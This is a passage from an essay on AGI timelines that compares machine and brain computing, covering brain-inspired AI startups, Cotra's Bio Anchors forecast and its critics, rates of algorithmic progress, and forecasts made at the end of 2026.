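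A thousandfold gain in data efficiency would reduce Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens to 36 billion, still at least 12 times what a person encounters. Smith has also talked about a million-fold improvement, which would leave 36 million tokens, or about what a child hears in five years. That would make the machine more data-efficient than the brain. *Taking Flight*, in which Index Ventures explains its decision to invest in the lab, refers more cautiously to "orders of magnitude" and to learning methods that have yet to be discovered.

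Smith suspects that such models might be larger than today's, because the brain does more computing for each token. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain listening to ordinary speech performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations for every token it hears. Training a network that uses 100 billion weights at a time takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 6 × 10¹¹, which is 500 times fewer. A model that did more computing on each sentence might need fewer sentences, but its training wouldn't necessarily take less computing overall.

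TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) reported that in January the lab had 11 people, $180 million and a plan to release some research soon. In October it raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reported that it had no product on sale. The lab has not yet achieved the thousandfold gain it is aiming for, and the work its founders described was their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which could be valuable but has nothing to do with brains.

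The startup Flourish is trying to apply neuroscience much more literally. Its founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer. Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* that the company raised $500 million in June, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos. Flourish plans to put electron microscopes in its own laboratory and study cortical columns, small cylinders of tissue that may be the cortex's repeating unit. The founders hope to find the brain's "core algorithm" in these columns and build AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026).

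Flourish says that a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. That is roughly the ratio of the power supplied to each, and it doesn't measure how much computation either does with that power.

The company can afford the wiring diagram. A column has on the order of 10,000 neurons. Even if each took 40 hours to proofread, the work would take 200 years of labour and cost $4 million at $10 an hour. Getting from the diagram to an algorithm is much harder, as Jonas and Kording found with their games chip, and there may be no single algorithm to find.

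Flourish has the advantage over them that it can run new experiments on living tissue and test each guess by building it into a network and seeing whether the network learns better. Like McCulloch and Pitts, it doesn't need to be right about the brain for that to work. The company expects a breakthrough within five years, and before then it wants to put a model that keeps learning on consumer devices. Tech Times noted that, as of June, the company had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions.

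## The timelines that follow from each view

Few people with a view about the brain give a date as definite as Flourish's five years, but every view implies something about when AGI will arrive and how fast machines will improve afterwards. Arrival and speed of improvement are separate questions, since AGI could arrive late and then improve very quickly.

### If the brain is some kind of limit

A capability ceiling would limit how far machines can progress, but it wouldn't determine when they reach that limit. In Deutsch's view, AGI requires a new idea about how minds create explanations. Nobody can predict from trends in chips or test scores when someone will have that idea, so it could come next year or in three hundred years. His view allows for fast change afterwards, since it sets no limit on how fast machines can think.

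Cannell's claim that the brain is near an efficiency limit leads to a more definite forecast. If brains used a million times more energy than necessary, chips could double in efficiency about 20 more times after matching them, which would take two decades at one doubling a year. An AI good at designing chips might achieve those gains in a year or two, leaving people little time to react. If the brain is within a factor of ten of the limit, as Cannell calculates, machines will match it late and have only three or four doublings left for sudden gains afterwards.

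This may be right about chips, but AGI doesn't have to wait for a chip as efficient as a brain. Byrnes's server used a thousand times the brain's power and cost only $2 an hour to run. A thousand is about ten doublings, so at one doubling a year, a company willing to pay for that much electricity can have AGI ten years earlier. Progress also wouldn't end when chips stopped improving, because companies could buy more of them and researchers could find better algorithms. If better algorithms tripled what a chip could do each year, which is at the low end of recent estimates, a millionfold gain would take less than 13 years. Cannell's limit on hardware wouldn't prevent that gain, though researchers may not be able to keep up the pace for so long.

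### If someone copies the brain or finds its algorithm

Schons's dates for emulating a human brain range from the late 2040s to the 2090s. If emulation were the only route to AGI, people would at least have warning, because a convincing emulation of a mouse brain would come first.

Byrnes's guess of a few decades for AGI with a brain-like algorithm is harder to check, because no trend measures how close anyone is to finding such an algorithm. The change could also be much more sudden. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years (a billion seconds). One H100 chip running at full speed would also take 32 years, but 10,000 of them could do the work in 28 hours if it divided evenly among them. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $560,000.

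A real project would cost more than that, because chips rarely run at full speed and the first hundred attempts would probably fail. But even a thousand times that price is only a third of what investors put into Flapping Airplanes and Flourish in 2026. If Byrnes is right, the computing for AGI may already be affordable, and a small group that found the missing idea could use it at once.

### Counting the brain's operations

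Forecasters can also use the brain only as a benchmark, without understanding how it works. They estimate how much computing it does, work out when machines will have that much, and assume that AGI will arrive at about that time.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method to Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Their date now looks good, but that may be luck, since the same method gave Moravec both 2010 and 2040.

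Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that these forecasts estimated when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000, but left out how much more computing it would take to find a program worth running on it.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra (2020) tried to estimate that missing cost in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. TAI is transformative AI, which would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling in two and a half years instead of 25. It differs slightly from AGI, because a machine could do this while still being worse than people at some things. Bio Anchors estimates when a developer will be able to afford the computing to train one model that could have this effect on growth.

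Cotra started from the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then estimated the computing needed for training as

*F* × *H* × *KP*^α.

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", which is the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Its value is 10¹⁶. *P* is the number of weights, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and *KP*^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many weights needs about six times as many examples.

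The horizon, *H*, is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, and it is the hardest to estimate. It is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but may be ten minutes for one that plays StarCraft, because the game has to end first. For an animal under natural selection, it can be years, because the outcome is whether the animal reproduces. Cotra's middle case has a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Her median for that case is 3 × 10³⁴ operations, which implies about 10¹⁴ examples.

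She had three versions of this calculation, with short, medium and long horizons, and three other anchors:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes roughly 1,000 times what a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
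| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with 10²⁴ operations, the same figure used in the calculation for Byrnes's view. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because machines need far more data than children do and lack the head start that evolution gives a baby. She then lowered the probability of very low figures, reasoning that if transformative AI cost only a few million dollars, some company would have built it already. This raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

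The evolution anchor multiplies time by population. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that each did about 10,000 operations a second, like a nematode worm:

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹.

Later retellings of the 10⁴¹ estimate give figures up to 10,000 times larger. The estimate leaves out the animals' environment, which a program that reran evolution would also have to simulate. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described is also a problem, since evolution on most planets might need far more than 10⁴¹ operations to produce beings who could make such an estimate. But engineers would need to simulate far fewer worms than evolution produced. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that this much computing or less would be enough.

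The extreme anchors have little effect on the median. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%, so the median of the whole distribution falls close to the medium-horizon figure. Cotra told Filan that the median hardly moved when she gave every anchor equal weight, or when she dropped all but the three based on horizons. But the full range of answers covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

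### From a number of operations to a year

The other half of the forecast is about when anyone could afford so much computing. Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, lists the three trends Cotra used. The price of computing halves every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. And better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years. With the faster rate for algorithms, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows each year by a factor of

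2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.6.

Cotra's spreadsheet begins in 2025 with a training run that costs $1 billion and does 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The medium-horizon anchor requires 75 million times as many. If the number of operations grows 2.6-fold a year, training runs reach that size in about 19 years, in 2044.

The full calculation also allowed for the wide spread around each anchor and for trends that eventually end. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In August 2022 she moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

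### The objection to the whole method

Yudkowsky thought the method would fail with any choice of numbers, because brains and machines use computing differently. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the objection in *Biological Anchors* (2022) by comparing eyes with telescopes. Both form images with lenses, but they differ so much in every way that matters that nobody could design a telescope by measuring an eye. On this view, the evolution anchor is even worse, because researchers testing ideas in a laboratory have little in common with worms eating one another, and the number of worms can't show how much work the researchers have to do. Yudkowsky also expected someone to find a better approach to AI well before 2050.

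*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answered that most of his criticism was aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make. The report estimates when training one huge model by brute force would become affordable. Epoch AI's guide suggests reading that as a "soft upper bound", since a cleverer method could get there sooner. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but Cotra also gave 2050 as her own median. If brute force is the slowest of several routes, the median for AGI by any route should be earlier than the median for brute force. (She did also list reasons for delay, such as a shortage of suitable data.)

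Another worry is how easily the answer changes with the inputs. Kokotajlo remembers going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing each number he disagreed with, and ending up with a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should think that result came from the spreadsheet rather than from the intuitions of the person filling it in. Kokotajlo answered that using it had changed his intuitions. Both points could be right. Someone can use a model like this to work out what follows from their beliefs about chips and algorithms, but not to check whether those beliefs are correct.

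### Twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which credits Cotra with foreseeing the data centre boom and the steady gains from larger training runs. He attributes her forecast's late date mostly to one input, algorithmic progress.

GPT-3, the most advanced model when Cotra wrote, took about 10²³ operations to train. Her middle estimate was close to 10³⁵, so effective compute had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, that takes 12/log₁₀ *g* years. Alexander says that the old forecasts expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and that the real figure, from Epoch AI's data, was 10.7:

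12/log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, and 12/log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

Counting from 2020, that gives 2042 and 2032. The 3.6 may be a mistake, because Alexander also gives it as the growth in raw computing that Epoch AI measured, before any gain from algorithms. Cotra's own inputs for the years after 2025 come to 2.6, which would take about 28 years. Using that figure makes her forecast look even slower, which strengthens Alexander's point. He reports that when John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later model of the same kind, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

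Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress, because by 2019 matching a 2012 network was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the hardest tasks still had plenty.

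The choice of anchor matters less the faster effective compute grows. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take about 31 years to grow by that much at 2.6-fold a year, but less than 13 years at 10.7-fold.

A critic on LessWrong judged Cotra's method more harshly than Alexander did. Multiplying guesses together can give a decent answer if each is roughly right, since five independent errors of a factor of two usually combine into an error of about a factor of five. But if one guess has nothing to do with reality, averaging it with others doesn't help, and the critic thought the worms showed that Cotra's method produced such guesses. The critic also thought that Yudkowsky's new approach had already arrived in models that reason at length before they answer, which Alexander treats as a bend in the trend. Another commenter partly defended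 Cotra, because long reasoning can soon cost more than hiring a person.

The critic has a point about reasoning, because Bio Anchors measures a model by the computing used to train it and leaves out the computing it does while answering. But reasoning models are still large neural networks of the kind Cotra envisioned. She was right that scaling up existing methods would achieve a lot, although Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than she forecast.

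### How fast algorithms improve

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are well above what Cotra assumed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about threefold, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed fourfold. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated about sixfold. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in computing, a sixfold gain would cover the twelve orders of magnitude in nine years, by 2029.

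MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher number, but it measures how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once some model already has it. Later developers know that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the first developer's methods. Using the 60× rate to forecast when an ability will first appear would therefore be a mistake.

Anthropic has since published evidence that algorithms matter even more than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of the computing used have usually been too high.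 Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

These figures allow a rough comparison between the models and Cotra's anchors. Her anchors assume the methods of 2020, so 10²⁶ operations in 2026 must be multiplied by the gains from six years of algorithmic progress. If those gains are threefold a year, the total is about 7 × 10²⁸, just past the lifetime anchor. If they are sixfold, it is about 5 × 10³⁰, close to the short-horizon anchor. Both totals are far below the roughly 10³⁵ at the middle of her forecast, yet these models often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day.

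Alexander thinks such abilities rule out the short-horizon anchor, since machines can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and have moved on to longer ones. But he confuses the time a person would need for a task with Cotra's horizon, which is the wait for feedback during training. Models have learned to do day-long jobs even though much of their training consisted of predicting the next fragment of text, which gives feedback almost immediately. This makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible. Several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training.

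The size of the models is also a problem for Cotra's comparison with the brain. If one of these Claude models was trained on as much text as Qwen3, at six training operations per weight for each token, it can't have used more than about 460 billion weights at a time. At the speed of ordinary speech, a model of that size does about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, about 3,000 times fewer than Cotra expected and 300 times fewer than her estimate for the brain. In 2020 she considered whether a model running on 10¹¹ or 10¹² operations a second would be enough, and thought it "quite unlikely". It would mean that engineers had designed networks far more efficient than the brain.

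She may still be right, because no model has transformed the economy in her sense. Models also make up for some of their small size by writing out long reasoning that a person would not need. But it's now hard to argue that a machine must match the brain's computing rate before it can do a professional's work.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The best-known recent forecast no longer depends on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a group led by Kokotajlo, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Before this update, even the author with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of the first milestone before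 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one of the leading companies.

The forecast moved a long way because of one estimate about one company. If AI speeds up research only where a computer can check the results, the acceleration may fade when researchers reach problems whose results a computer can't check well.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Some of the gap comes from the two sides forecasting different events, since a machine could replace AI researchers years before machines do every job. Erdil considers a very early date less likely than the other side does, but still possible. He gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will improve itself until it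 is better than any human expert.

Emulation comes last even on Erdil's timetable. Schons's earliest date for a human emulation is several years after 2040 and about two decades after the AI Futures Project's date. For emulation to come first, AI research would have to stall for a long time while brain mapping proceeded as planned.

The table sets the date that each view implies beside what has happened so far.

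| View | Implied date | How it has fared by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No mind can be more capable than a human one (Deutsch) | None for AGI, and nothing beyond human understanding afterwards | Machines have passed the best people at Go and solved famous problems in mathematics, but nobody has found an idea that people could never understand |
| The brain is near the efficiency limit (Cannell) | Near the end of Moore's law, then few sudden gains from hardware | Better algorithms, which a limit on hardware doesn't restrict, have produced much of the progress |
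| Emulation comes first (Schons's dates) | Late 2040s to the 2090s | Nobody has fully emulated even a worm, and AI forecasts are much earlier |
| A brain-like algorithm comes first (Byrnes) | A few decades, then possibly very fast change | Nobody has found the algorithm, and language models have advanced without it |
| AGI arrives when computers match the brain (Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg) | 2010, later 2040 (Moravec); late 2020s (Kurzweil and Legg) | 2010 was wrong, and the late 2020s are close to the AI Futures Project's forecast |
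| AGI arrives when training at a biological scale is affordable (Cotra) | 2050, later 2040 | Effective compute grew much faster than she assumed, and newer inputs give about 2030 |
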